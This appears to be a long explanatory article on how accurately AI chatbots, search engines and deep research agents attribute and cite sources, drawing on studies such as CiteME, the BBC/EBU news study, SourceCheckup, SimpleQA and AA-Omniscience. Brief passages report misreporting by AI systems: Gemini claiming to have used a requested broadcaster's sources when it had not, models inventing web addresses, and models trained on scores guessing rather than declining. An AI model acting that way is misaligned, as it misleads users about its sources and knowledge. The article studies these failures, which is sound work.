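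In an earlier test of ChatGPT alone, reported in Columbia Journalism Review's *How ChatGPT Search (Mis)represents Publisher Content* (2024), ChatGPT gave partly or entirely wrong answers for 153 of 200 quotations, or 76.5 percent, and indicated difficulty seven times. That test scored the date as well as the publisher and address, so the drop to 134 wrong answers a few months later does not necessarily mean ChatGPT improved by that much. OpenAI called it "an atypical test of our product" and complained that the Tow Center had withheld its data. The Tow Center replied that it had described its method to OpenAI but had not shared the data before publication.

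OpenAI reasonably objected that the test was atypical, and the Tow Center acknowledged in the larger study that its design might not reflect how people normally use these tools. Someone who has an exact quotation would probably paste it into a search engine. But publishers have good reason to care about the result, because they lose readers when a chatbot credits their reporting to someone else.

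Both tests also recorded only one answer per query, although answers vary. When the researchers asked ChatGPT twice about the same *Washington Post* article, it first credited the *New York Times* and then got everything right. Answers may vary partly because chatbots don't search the web for every question. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) reports that hours after the United States captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, ChatGPT denied it had happened. When the Tow Center asked the same question two days after the raid, ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly.

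In *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2025), the Tow Center extended the task to news photographs. It asked seven chatbots for the location, date and photographer of ten pictures. Of 280 answers, 14 (5 percent) had all three right. GPT-5, the newest model tested, got all three right in just over a quarter of its answers, partly because it sometimes seemed to search for the image itself. The others mostly searched for a text description they had generated from the picture. Grok read "Venice Beach" on a shirt in a photograph of floods in Valencia and placed the scene in Venice, Italy.

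### The paper behind a sentence

Research papers contain many sentences whose sources are already known. In *CiteME*, Press, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2024) took excerpts from recent machine-learning papers, hid the citation, and asked models for the title of the cited paper. One suitable sentence mentions a database of 10,297 papers from five years of a conference, and the model has to name the paper that introduced the database.

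Many citations don't point clearly to one work, so such sentences have to be chosen carefully. Press and colleagues sampled four older collections and judged an average of only 21 percent of the excerpts suitable. The rest were too vague, cited nothing as evidence, or revealed the answer by naming the author or the method. Four graduate students chose the excerpts for the team's own test by hand.

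They then removed every excerpt for which GPT-4o could name the paper from memory in five attempts. This eliminated 124 of the 254 excerpts and left 130. Without search, the models' scores on these ranged from 4.2 percent for Llama 3 to 18.5 percent for Claude 3 Opus. These low scores cover only excerpts that GPT-4o, one of the best models of the time, had failed to identify. On all 254 excerpts, GPT-4o could have scored up to 49 percent.

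Press and colleagues also built CiteAgent, a program that lets a model search a database of research papers, open the results and select one. With it, GPT-4o found 35.3 percent of the papers. Twenty human experts, who had at most two minutes for each excerpt, found 69.7 percent and took 38 seconds on average. The time limit probably lowered their score. When a second expert tried the same excerpt, at least one of the two found the right paper 93 percent of the time.

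Press and colleagues examined 50 of CiteAgent's failures. In half, it misread the excerpt, for example by searching for an author whose name belonged to a different citation in the same sentence. In 32 percent, it settled for a paper that roughly matched. In the remaining 18 percent, it selected a paper that discussed the correct one.

Scores rose quickly with newer models and better search tools. OpenAI's o1-preview reached 61.3 percent with CiteAgent, but it named 38.7 percent of the papers without searching, so much of its advantage may have come from memory. *CiteGuard* (Choi, Guo and colleagues, 2025) let models search the full text of papers and read the sentences around the excerpt, whereas CiteAgent's searches covered only titles and abstracts. With CiteGuard, GPT-4o's score rose to 45.1 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 reached 68.1 percent, about level with the human experts.

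Part of the remaining gap comes from the scoring rule, which accepts only the paper that the original author cited and so can count a good citation as a mistake. Choi and colleagues asked annotators with a background in computer science whether other suggestions offered equally good or better evidence. The annotators accepted GPT-4o's first suggestion 62.9 percent of the time, while it matched the author's choice 45.1 percent of the time.

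*ATTRICITE* (Choi, Guo and colleagues, 2026), by much of the same team, introduces a newer and larger collection. Its test set has 299 excerpts from computer-science papers published in 2025. A version of Google's Gemma 4 small enough for other people to download and run found 72.0 percent of the cited papers, and GPT-5.4-mini found 63.7 percent. Claude Haiku 4.5 found 32.8 percent, but more than half of its attempts ended in an error before it selected any paper, so its score is a poor measure of its ability to recognize a source.

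| System | Whose excerpts | Search | Right paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | Press and colleagues | No | 18.5% |
| GPT-4o with CiteAgent | Press and colleagues | Yes | 35.3% |
| o1-preview | Press and colleagues | No | 38.7% |
| o1-preview with CiteAgent | Press and colleagues | Yes | 61.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 with CiteGuard | Press and colleagues | Yes | 68.1% |
| Human experts, two minutes | Press and colleagues | Yes | 69.7% |
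| GPT-5.4-mini with CiteGuard | Choi and colleagues | Yes | 63.7% |
| Gemma 4 with CiteGuard | Choi and colleagues | Yes | 72.0% |

The last two rows don't show that a model now outperforms the experts, since no people tried the newer excerpts. The newer set is also easier in one respect, because it contains only excerpts whose source appeared in the top 20 results of at least one simple search using the excerpt's own words. A program without a language model, which searched for the first eight significant words of each excerpt and took the top result, scored 35.5 percent.

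The newer study also separates failing to find a paper from failing to recognize it. The right paper appeared in GPT-5.4-mini's search results for 70.9 percent of the excerpts, and the model selected it 89.8 percent of the time when it appeared, for an overall score of 63.7 percent. The model never saw the right paper for about 29 of every 100 excerpts and saw it but chose another for about 7, so the score mostly reflects the quality of the search.

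A system can also miss many sources without inventing any. *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026) tested whether deep research agents could find the 19 papers behind a published table of calcium-binding measurements. The best agent found about half and GPT-5.5 found 38.9 percent, but GPT-5.5 and four other agents made up no references.

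### The later life of the 60 percent figure

News outlets reported the Tow Center's figure within days and soon began quoting it without the task it measured. Fortune (2025) kept the essential qualifier, reporting that AI search engines were wrong over 60 percent of the time "when citing news". TechSpot dropped it and called AI search engines "inaccurate 60 percent of the time". GovTech's *How often do AI search engines cite incorrect sources?* gives the answer as "Sixty percent of the time" but goes on to describe the excerpts and the queries.

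Enterprise AI World's *What Consumer AI Gets Wrong*, a column that took the figure from a report in Ars Technica, changed it more. The columnist writes that generative AI results in general "can be up to 60% wrong", which makes "more than 60" a maximum and applies a test of search tools to all chatbots. From this, the columnist infers that consumer AI may be wrong more often than right, and that people might be better off doing the opposite of what it advises. But the Tow Center's testers asked the tools only where an article had appeared, not for advice or other facts.

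Researchers also overstate the result. Suzgun and colleagues cite the Tow Center among the evidence that citations in AI-generated text often fail to support the claims beside them. The Tow Center tested whether chatbots could identify the publisher of text it gave them, not whether the pages they cited supported their claims.

The figure's age is another reason for caution in 2026. The Tow Center ran its test in February 2025, on products that included Grok 2 and a trial version of Grok 3. Grok 3 misidentified 94 percent of the news excerpts, while a year later Grok 4 answered 95.0 percent of the BBC questions correctly. Because the tasks differed, those two numbers can't show how much Grok improved at naming sources, but they do show that it would be misleading to quote the older one as Grok's general error rate.

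The study also has no human comparison. The closest substitute is a Google search, because the researchers used only excerpts for which an ordinary search returned the original article among the first three results. A person who pasted in the excerpt would have seen the article in the results every time, which makes the tools' failures hard to excuse. But the comparison favors Google, because the researchers left out any excerpt whose source the search failed to find. People do much worse when they have no exact wording to search for, and the experts missed 30 percent of the machine-learning papers.

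The *CiteME* figures are also dated. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (October 2026) still reported in the present tense that language models identify the correct source paper with 4.2 to 18.5 percent accuracy, compared with 69.7 percent for people. Those model scores are from 2024, and the models were tested without search, which the human experts could use.

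## Whether the cited source supports the statement

People usually ask a chatbot about a subject, and rarely ask which newspaper printed a quotation. They get an answer with links beside the sentences, and those links help only if the linked pages support what the sentences say.

Researchers check whether cited sources support an answer by splitting it into statements, pairing each statement with its citations, and judging whether each cited page supports the statement fully, partly or not at all. Wang and colleagues do the same with machine-written Wikipedia articles, and Wiki Education does it with articles by new editors. The result depends heavily on how researchers treat missing citations, partial support and pages that won't open.

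### Scoring an answer with five citations

Liu and colleagues asked annotators whether they could truthfully put "according to the citation" in front of each statement. The annotators read each statement in the context of the question and the rest of the answer, because a sentence such as "Yes, it is wrong" is unclear on its own. The researchers used these judgments to calculate citation recall, the share of statements that their citations fully support, and citation precision, the share of citations that support their statement.

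Suppose a search engine answers a question about the invented railway bridge in four sentences.

| Sentence | What the cited pages contain | Fully supported | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge opened in 1896 and cost $60,000. | Page A has the date, page B the cost | Yes | 2 of 2 |
| It carried coal trains. | Page A confirms it, page C is about another bridge | Yes | 1 of 2 |
| A flood closed it for two years. | Page D mentions the flood but not the length of the closure | No | 0 of 1 |
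| The railway sold it in 1950. | No citation | No | None given |

Two of the four sentences have full support, so citation recall is 50 percent. Three of the five citations count, so citation precision is 60 percent.

Pages A and B both count because together they support the first sentence. Page D also gives partial support, but it doesn't count because no other page supplies the missing two years.

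The uncited fourth sentence lowers recall but does not affect precision, so a system that cites rarely but accurately can have high precision and low recall. Liu and colleagues expect a citation for every statement about the outside world, even "The sky is blue". They exempt only sentences such as questions to the user and the system's remarks about itself.

If page D is a dead link and the checker counts it as a failure, both rates stay the same. If the checker instead drops the flood sentence and its citation, recall rises to 67 percent and precision to 75 percent. Dropping the uncited sentence too would leave two sentences, both supported, and raise recall to 100 percent. Liu and colleagues gave their annotators a separate label for dead links and pages behind a paywall. Their formula for precision divides by the number of citations in the answer, so, read literally, it treats a citation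 to an inaccessible page as unsupported.

### The first large test

In February and March 2023, Liu and colleagues put 1,450 queries to each of four search engines that wrote their own answers: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. The queries included old Google searches, new questions from Reddit, debate topics and essay questions from the entrance exam of All Souls College, Oxford. The researchers screened and trained 34 annotators, who spent about four minutes on each answer with citations.

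On average, citations fully supported 51.5 percent of the sentences, and 74.5 percent of the citations supported their sentence. The same answers therefore had a failure rate of 48.5 percent for sentences and 25.5 percent for citations, so "a quarter of AI citations are wrong" and "half of AI sentences are unsupported" are both correct reports of the study.

YouChat, which often gave no citations and had a recall of 11.1 percent, lowered the average for sentences considerably. The other three systems ranged from 58.7 to 68.7 percent and averaged 65. Bing Chat had the best precision, 89.5 percent, but only the third-best recall, so its citations usually supported the statements they were attached to, but many of its sentences lacked adequate citations.

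Recall also differed by type of question, at 63.4 percent for Google queries with a short answer on Wikipedia and 44.3 percent for the Oxford essay questions. Liu and colleagues suspect that the systems wrote unsupported sentences when their searches returned nothing that directly answered the question. An encyclopedia article probably falls between these cases, since it includes many simple facts but also passages on causes and importance that may not appear on any single page.

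Missing support was not obvious to a casual reader. Before seeing the citations, annotators rated the answers 4.5 out of 5 for usefulness on average. Even with the cited pages open, support was sometimes a matter of judgment. When three people rated the same 250 answers, any two agreed about 82 percent of the time on whether a sentence was fully supported.

### From the statement to the whole answer

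A 2025 medical study produced one of the best-known figures near 30 percent, and a much higher one from the same answers. Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and colleagues described a program called SourceCheckup in *Nature Communications*. According to *The Citation Accuracy Crisis*, an account of the study on the trade site Everything PR News, they used 800 medical questions. Half came from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice, and GPT-4o wrote the other half from Mayo Clinic reference pages.

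The researchers put the questions to seven language models, including Claude 2.1, Mistral Medium, and both GPT-4o and Gemini with and without web search. SourceCheckup split each answer into statements, downloaded the cited pages, and used GPT-4 to judge whether each page supported its statement. This produced about 58,000 statement-source pairs, roughly ten per answer.

Three doctors judged 400 of the pairs for comparison. Any two doctors agreed 86.1 percent of the time on average, and the program agreed with the doctors' consensus 88.7 percent of the time. These two percentages aren't comparable, so they don't support Everything PR News's conclusion that the program judges citations better than the average doctor. If the doctors chose between two labels and the consensus was the majority view, the 86.1 percent figure means that the average doctor agreed with the consensus about 93 percent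 of the time. Comparing the program with that figure slightly favors the doctors, because each doctor's own vote counted toward the consensus. The program still came close to the doctors' reliability, which is a good result for a fully automatic check.

The pages that GPT-4o with web search cited did not support about 30 percent of its statements, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one unsupported statement. Across all the models, between 50 and 90 percent of answers were not fully supported. Everything PR News also writes that no system gave fully supported answers more than half the time, which contradicts its figure for GPT-4o with web search.

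An answer counts as fully supported only if every statement in it passes, much as a reference counted as fully correct only if every detail was right. If each statement has a 70 percent chance of support, independently of the others, then the chance that all *n* statements in an answer have support is

0.7ⁿ

This is 49 percent for an answer with two statements, 24 percent for four, and about 6 percent for eight. By this calculation, GPT-4o would rarely have given a fully supported answer of eight statements, yet slightly more than half of its answers passed.

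The errors must therefore have clustered in some of the answers, as they did with the fully correct references from early 2025. Just under half of the answers contained all the unsupported statements. If the answers were about equally long, around 60 percent of the statements in a flawed answer lacked support, or five out of eight. If the errors had been independent, nearly every answer would have been flawed, but a typical one would have had only two or three unsupported statements.

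Very short answers could explain part of the gap, since an answer with one or two statements is more likely to be fully supported, but they are unlikely to explain all of it. If errors were independent, fewer than a quarter of the answers would have been fully supported even with four statements per answer.

If the cited source does not support one statement in an answer, the other statements in that answer are more likely to be unsupported too, perhaps because the system found poor pages for that question. Checking eight statements from one answer therefore gives much less information about a system than checking one statement from each of eight answers.

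Inferring the share of supported statements from the share of fully supported answers is equally risky. Suppose a headline reads "half of AI answers are not fully supported," and each answer contains eight statements. If the errors were independent, about 92 percent of the statements would be supported. If they clustered as GPT-4o's do, the share would be closer to 70 percent.

The researchers also had clinicians check about 100 answers to a standard set of health questions. The clinicians rated 40.4 percent as fully supported, compared with 42.4 percent for the automatic judge. The similar totals suggest that the low share of fully supported answers is not just a product of the automatic judge. They don't prove that the two agreed about individual answers, since mistakes in opposite directions can cancel out.

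The 90 percent figure is also not directly comparable with the web search results, because the models without web access gave working web addresses only 40 to 70 percent of the time. Many of their statements therefore failed before anyone could check them against a page. GPT-4o, Claude 2.1 and Mistral Medium are several generations old by late 2026.

Everything PR News says later work has confirmed the range of 50 to 90 percent, and cites the mental health study, in which GPT-4o fabricated 19.9 percent of references. But that study tested whether the cited works existed, not whether they supported any statement.

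### News answers with a significant issue

In the largest study of news answers, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists judged each answer as a whole. The BBC worked on the study with the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions in 14 languages, and collected the answers between May 24 and June 10, 2025.

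The questions came from real searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" Journalists rated the answers without knowing which assistant had written them. They assessed each answer's accuracy, sourcing, context, separation of fact from opinion, and any opinions it attributed to their own organization. For each criterion, they chose between no issues, some issues and significant issues. An inaccuracy was significant if it could materially mislead a reader.

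Of 2,709 answers, 45 percent had at least one significant issue, and 81 percent had at least one issue when minor ones were included. 31 percent had a significant issue with sourcing and 20 percent had one with accuracy. These two figures are the ones near 20 to 30 percent, and they overlap because one answer can have both issues.

The assistants differed much more in sourcing than in accuracy.

| Assistant | Any significant issue | Sourcing | Factual accuracy, without quotations |
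|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% |
| All four | 45% | 31% | 17% |

Gemini had by far the most sourcing problems but the fewest answers with significant factual errors, so a reader who judged the four assistants by their citations would have thought it the least accurate. The published figure is 20 percent, rather than the 17 percent in the table, because it includes misquotations. Including them puts all four assistants between 18 and 22 percent.

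More than half of the answers with a significant sourcing issue came from Gemini. Without it, the share of answers with such an issue falls from 31 to 18 percent. Accuracy problems were about equally common in all four products. When EBU (2025) announced the results, its deputy director general called the failings "systemic", which is a fair description of the accuracy problems but less so of the sourcing problems.

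The wording of the prompts may have caused some of Gemini's failures. The broadcasters began each question with a request such as "Use NPR sources where possible." In 54 percent of its answers, Gemini made claims about its sources that were wrong or impossible to check, often crediting the named broadcaster while linking to another site or to nothing. No other assistant made such claims in more than 4 percent of its answers. BBC/EBU suggest that Gemini was saying it had followed the request without doing so. Most people don't name a broadcaster in their questions, so they might see this fault less often.

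Gemini also gave no link to a specific page in 42 percent of its answers, including some of those already mentioned. The study counts a missing source as a significant sourcing issue, so the 31 percent includes both answers without links and answers whose links didn't support them. A companion BBC/EBU toolkit lists invented links, pages that are hard to open and unverifiable claims about sources as separate errors, but the published sourcing rate combines them.

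Copilot's sourcing was among the best, and its 37 percent is explained more by the 23 percent of its answers that lacked important context. Missing context is closer to low coverage than to a false or unsupported statement, but the 45 percent includes all of these.

In May 2025, a month after Pope Francis died, ChatGPT told the Finnish broadcaster Yle that he was the current pope and cited Wikipedia's article about Yle, which didn't support the claim. Copilot told the BBC that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a BBC article from 2006. That article may well have supported the statement, but the information was almost 20 years out of date.

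*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, therefore also examines whether a source is good enough for the reader's purpose. Neither citation recall nor citation precision would detect the problem with the 2006 article, because both compare the sentence only with the cited page.

The BBC had run a smaller study in December 2024, and the answers it collected in the two rounds show some improvement. The share with any significant issue fell from 51 percent of 362 answers to 37 percent of 237, and the share with a significant accuracy issue fell from 31 to 25 percent. The BBC used paid versions of three of the assistants in the first round and free versions in the second, which should have made improvement harder. But the broadcasters had to choose the second round's questions further in advance, so that round had fewer fast-moving stories, which the assistants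 handle badly.

Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), a July report on an event in Geneva, still cites the 45 and 31 percent figures from the year before. Those figures describe free products from the early summer of 2025, when ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o and Gemini on 2.5 Flash. By the time the study appeared in October, the free version of ChatGPT had moved to GPT-5.

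### Links and support in long research reports

Deep research agents cite far more pages than ordinary chatbots, so checking whether each page supports the statement citing it is laborious. A program can at least test whether the links work. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Delip Rao, Eric Wong and Chris Callison-Burch tested about 23,000 links from two deep research agents and eight models with web search, all of which had answered the same 100 research questions.

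Their program tried to open each link. If a page returned an error, the program looked for an old copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of the web. The researchers classed the link as stale if the archive had a copy, since the page had once existed, and as hallucinated if it didn't.

Depending on the system, 5 to 18 percent of links failed to open, and 3 to 13 percent were hallucinated by this definition. The researchers call the second range a lower bound. Some factors do lower the measured rate, such as invented addresses that redirect to a working home page. But one reason they give is that the archive is incomplete, which can only raise the rate, because a real page that the archive never saved would count as hallucinated.

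| System | Links | Failed to open | No archived copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% |
| OpenAI's deep research agent | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro's deep research agent | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% |

The researchers report that the two deep research agents invented 10.7 percent of their links, compared with 4.8 percent for the models with ordinary search. The difference comes from Google's agent, which supplied almost three-quarters of the agents' links and had the highest rate of any system. OpenAI's agent had a lower rate than most of the models with ordinary search. Two agents that differ this much don't show that deep research in general leads to more invented links.

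The number of links matters to a reader as well as the percentage. Google's agent gave an average of 113 links per report, about 15 of which had no archived copy. OpenAI's agent gave an average of 41, one or two of which had no archived copy.

In a second test, three newer models answered questions by experts in 32 fields and gave 168,021 links. The share that failed to open was 4.2 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5 percent for GPT-5.1 and 9.4 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude's rate ranged from 4.0 percent in mathematics to 17.4 percent in health care. These figures don't measure whether the pages that opened supported the models' statements.

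Published scores for how well citations support the statements in long reports vary widely. The same paper reports that systems scored between 78 and 94 percent for citation accuracy on DeepResearch Bench, which supplied the questions for its first test. On DRACO, a 2026 benchmark by Zhong and colleagues, the best system scored 65 percent for citation quality, one of the two areas where systems did worst. The tests use different questions and scoring rules, so the lower score doesn't mean that agents got worse. Everything PR News reports that DeepTRACE, a 2025 project by Venkit and colleagues, checked deep research agents statement by statement and found the same kinds of citation problems.

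DeepResearch Bench assumes that the cited pages can be opened, which could inflate its scores. Suppose a report has 100 citations, 18 of them dead, and 80 percent of the other 82 support their statements. A checker who skips the dead links would report 80 percent, even though a reader could confirm only about 66 of the 100 citations.

Scores for whole reports would be far worse than either figure. If a report has 41 citations and each one independently has a 94 percent chance of supporting its statement, all 41 would do so in only 8 percent of such reports. Errors probably cluster in reports as they do in medical answers, so the true share would be higher. But a long report will usually contain several bad citations even if the score for each citation is good, so a system can be very accurate and still make an unsupported claim in most of its reports.

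### Why search helps more with sources than with support

According to Everything PR News, retrieval removes invented addresses "by construction", because a model can cite only what it has retrieved. Commercial products evidently don't always enforce this. In the link study, none of the dead links from four OpenAI models had an archived copy to show that the page once existed. A system that copied addresses from real search results would be expected to return an old page now and then. This suggests that these models composed some addresses themselves, though the researchers couldn't inspect the products to confirm it.

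Search makes links much more likely to work. In the medical study, 30 to 60 percent of the addresses from models without web access were invalid. In the link study, where every system could search, 5 to 18 percent of links failed to open. The tests used different models and questions, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. But even with search, GPT-4o left about 30 percent of its medical statements unsupported, which is much higher than the share of dead links for any system in the link study.

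The system can copy a source's web address unchanged, but it writes the accompanying sentence itself, and the wording can depart from the source at several points.

Sometimes the model adds facts from memory and then cites a page it found. In a 2026 study described by Everything PR News, Chen and colleagues at Toronto asked GPT-4o to rank consumer SUVs. In the rankings, 16 percent of the names had no support in the search results the model had received. The links could all have been real, because the unsupported names came from the model's training.

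A model can also misrepresent a page it retrieved. In an answer to the Lithuanian broadcaster LRT, Gemini wrote that American tariffs on Canada and Mexico covered "fentanyl-related items". According to the White House page it cited, the tariffs were a punishment for failing to stop fentanyl trafficking. In other cases the change was small. ChatGPT wrote that the French politician Jordan Bardella lacked experience, while its source suggested that he lacked preparation. The Spanish broadcaster RTVE considered this difference very relevant.

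Errors also arise when a model combines several accurate pages. Yle's reviewers found that assistants often merged articles from different dates into one misleading account. Each page might support part of the sentence, but none would support the model's sequence of events. Encyclopedia articles carry the same risk because most paragraphs draw on several sources.

Liu and colleagues compared each sentence with the passage that supported it and found that systems whose wording was closer to their sources tended to have higher citation precision. Bing Chat copied the most and had the highest precision, but annotators rated its answers the least useful. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it copied material about biological evolution instead and cited it accurately. Annotators rated YouChat's answers the most useful, though it had the lowest precision.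 Four systems are too few to establish a general rule, but Bing Chat's answer shows how copying could improve a system's citation score while making its answers worse.

Broken links are much easier to repair. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch gave three models a short program that tests a link and looks for an archived copy, and let them replace the links that failed. The share of links the program confirmed as dead fell from 16.0 to 0.6 percent for GPT-5.1, from 6.1 to 0.1 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9 to 0.8 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The program couldn't determine the status of another 10 to 20 percent, mostly because of paywalls and sites that block automated visitors. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, ran the same check but kept proposing addresses that had already failed, in one case through 14 rounds.

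There is no equally simple test for support, because a person or program has to read the cited page and compare it with the sentence. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* mentions an automatic tool, SemanticCite, that classifies support correctly 84 percent of the time, but only works when it can open the source.

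## Answers to short factual questions

A short factual question, such as what year a bridge opened, has one right answer. A checker who already has that answer can mark a reply in seconds, whereas comparing a reply with its cited pages takes minutes. Testers can therefore ask every new model thousands of short factual questions and have a judge model mark the replies. Each model gets a single percentage, which is easy to quote as its general accuracy.

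In a short-answer test the tester chooses the questions, whereas a model writing an article can keep to facts it is likely to know. A model that doesn't know who engineered a bridge loses a point on the test, but in an article it might leave the name out. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) leaves open whether models that answer short questions well also write accurate long texts. Scores on multiple-choice tests are higher than the accuracy of whole articles.

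### Questions chosen because models got them wrong

A test that every model passes can't rank them, so testers look for questions that models fail. Wei and colleagues at OpenAI did this for SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 questions. Each has one undisputed answer that won't change over time, such as the date on which a Carrie Underwood album went gold. The question writers saw four answers to each question from OpenAI's models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and could keep the question only if at least one answer was wrong. A second person then answered it independently, and OpenAI dropped it if the two people disagreed.

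Selecting questions this way can greatly lower a score. Suppose testers write 1,000 questions about railway bridges, an old model answers 900 correctly, and the testers keep only the 100 it missed. A new model that correctly answers the 900 easy questions and 30 of the hard ones scores 93 percent on the full set but 30 percent on the published test. SimpleQA's filter was milder, because it kept a question if at least one of four answers was wrong.

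About 3,500 of the SimpleQA questions have Wikipedia among their sources, so they cover encyclopedic facts. They are not, however, a representative sample of the facts in an encyclopedia.

### SimpleQA and its revision

In SimpleQA, a judge model marks each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. A wrong answer counts as incorrect even if it is hedged. For example, if the question is which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina in the 2022 World Cup, the judge marks a reply that names both the right player and a teammate as incorrect.

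Wei and colleagues tested eight models in 2024, and two of them scored in the twenties. The table compares those two with the two best. Its last column shows the right answers minus the wrong ones.

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted | Correct minus incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 23.5% | 36.9% | 39.6% | −13.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 36.1% | 35.0% | −7.2 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 60.8% | 1.0% | −22.6 |
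| o1-preview | 42.7% | 48.1% | 9.2% | −5.4 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9 percent of the questions correctly and declined about half of the rest, so it was wrong on about a third of the questions rather than 71 percent. GPT-4o answered more questions correctly but almost never declined, so it gave far more wrong answers.

To combine the grades into one number, Wei and colleagues use an F-score, the harmonic mean of two rates: the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. With *c* correct answers, *t* attempts and *N* questions, it works out as

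F = 2*c* / (*N* + *t*)

They acknowledge that this score can reward guessing. Under the formula, a guess helps whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current score. GPT-4o had an F-score of 38.4 percent, so any guess with a chance above about 19 percent would help, including guesses that are wrong four times out of five. They suggest subtracting a penalty for each wrong answer instead. With a penalty of one point, as in the table, GPT-4o drops from second place to last of the four.

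A year later, Haas, Yona and colleagues cut the set to 1,000 questions in *SimpleQA Verified* (2025). They found wrong answers in the original answer key and many near-duplicate questions, including 119 about when Colombian municipalities were founded. When choosing among questions from the same source, they preferred one that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered incorrectly.

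Haas and colleagues also tracked how each step changed the score of one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Removing disputed questions, correcting answers and accepting a range for numerical ones raised its F-score from 54.0 to 58.4 percent. They then removed 73 questions that the leading models all answered correctly, to leave room for better models, and the score fell to 55.6 percent. That is close to the model's 55.1 percent on the original set, even though the questions are very different.

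The 55.6 percent score was the highest on the revised test in September 2025, ahead of GPT-5's. Current models are several generations newer and very probably score higher. On a similar set of questions, also without search, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 63.2 percent right, and its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, got 76.4 percent by December 2025. The SimpleQA scores in the twenties came from 2024 models.

### A hallucination rate of 59 percent

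Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, built a harder test that measures guessing separately. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes how a program wrote the test's 6,000 questions from authoritative sources, covering 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. To make sure the questions were difficult enough, the company tried them on models from many developers. Models can't search during the test, and they are told to answer only if they are confident, because declining is better than being wrong.

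A judge model gives one of four grades. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The answer "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply that the model isn't certain counts as not attempted. With *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* standing for the number of replies with each grade, in that order, and *N* for their total, Jackson and colleagues calculate three results:

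- accuracy = *c* / *N*
- hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)
- net score = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / *N*

The hallucination rate excludes correct answers and is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and questions the model declined to answer.

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts the hallucination rate of GPT-6.2 Astra at 59 percent in November 2026. This rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly. A model with this rate that answered 60 percent of the questions correctly would answer 59 percent of the other 40 percent wrongly, which is 23.6 percent of all questions. If it gave no partial answers, it would have attempted 83.6 percent of the questions, and about 28 percent of those attempts would be wrong.

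Astra probably did better than this hypothetical model. Only Claude Fable 5.2 had higher accuracy, so Astra presumably scored higher than Claude Opus 5.5, which answered about 65 percent of the questions correctly. If so, Astra gave wrong answers to at most about 21 percent of all the questions.

Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives the October rates for three other models. The table's last column is calculated from the other two, and the accuracy of Opus 5.5 is calculated from its hallucination rate and its net score of 48.

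| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, out of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented model | 60% | 59% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 50% | 17% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | 5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | 2% |

Astra and Opus ran at maximum effort, the setting that allows the most reasoning before an answer, and the two Gemini models ran at their "high" setting.

### More right answers and a worse rate

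Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate was almost three times Gemini 4 Argon's, but per 100 questions it gave ten more right answers and two or three more wrong ones. Most people would accept that trade, and Carbon also had the higher net score, 54 to 46.

The hallucination rate covers only the questions a model fails to answer correctly, so a model can give more right answers and fewer wrong ones than another and still have a higher rate. On the original 6,000 questions, Claude 4.5 Haiku had an accuracy of 16 percent and a hallucination rate of 26 percent. It declined most of the 84 percent it failed to answer correctly and was wrong on about 22 percent of the test. GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, later had an accuracy of 63 percent and a hallucination rate of 51 percent. It guessed on about half of the remaining 37 percent, so it was wrong on about 19 percent of the test.

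A model can therefore have the lowest rate without being knowledgeable. On one Artificial Analysis leaderboard from 2026, the very small MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1 percent. A program that declined every question would have a rate of zero and a net score of zero. Jackson and colleagues point out that this score would have placed it fourth among the 36 models in their first test. Most models at the time gave more wrong answers than right ones. GPT-5, for example, was right on 39 percent of the questions and had a hallucination rate of 81 percent, so it was wrong on about 49 percent.

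Jackson and colleagues, like earlier researchers, blame such guessing partly on how people test models. If only right answers count, a model might earn a point by guessing but never by declining to answer, so developers who train for high scores end up with models that guess.

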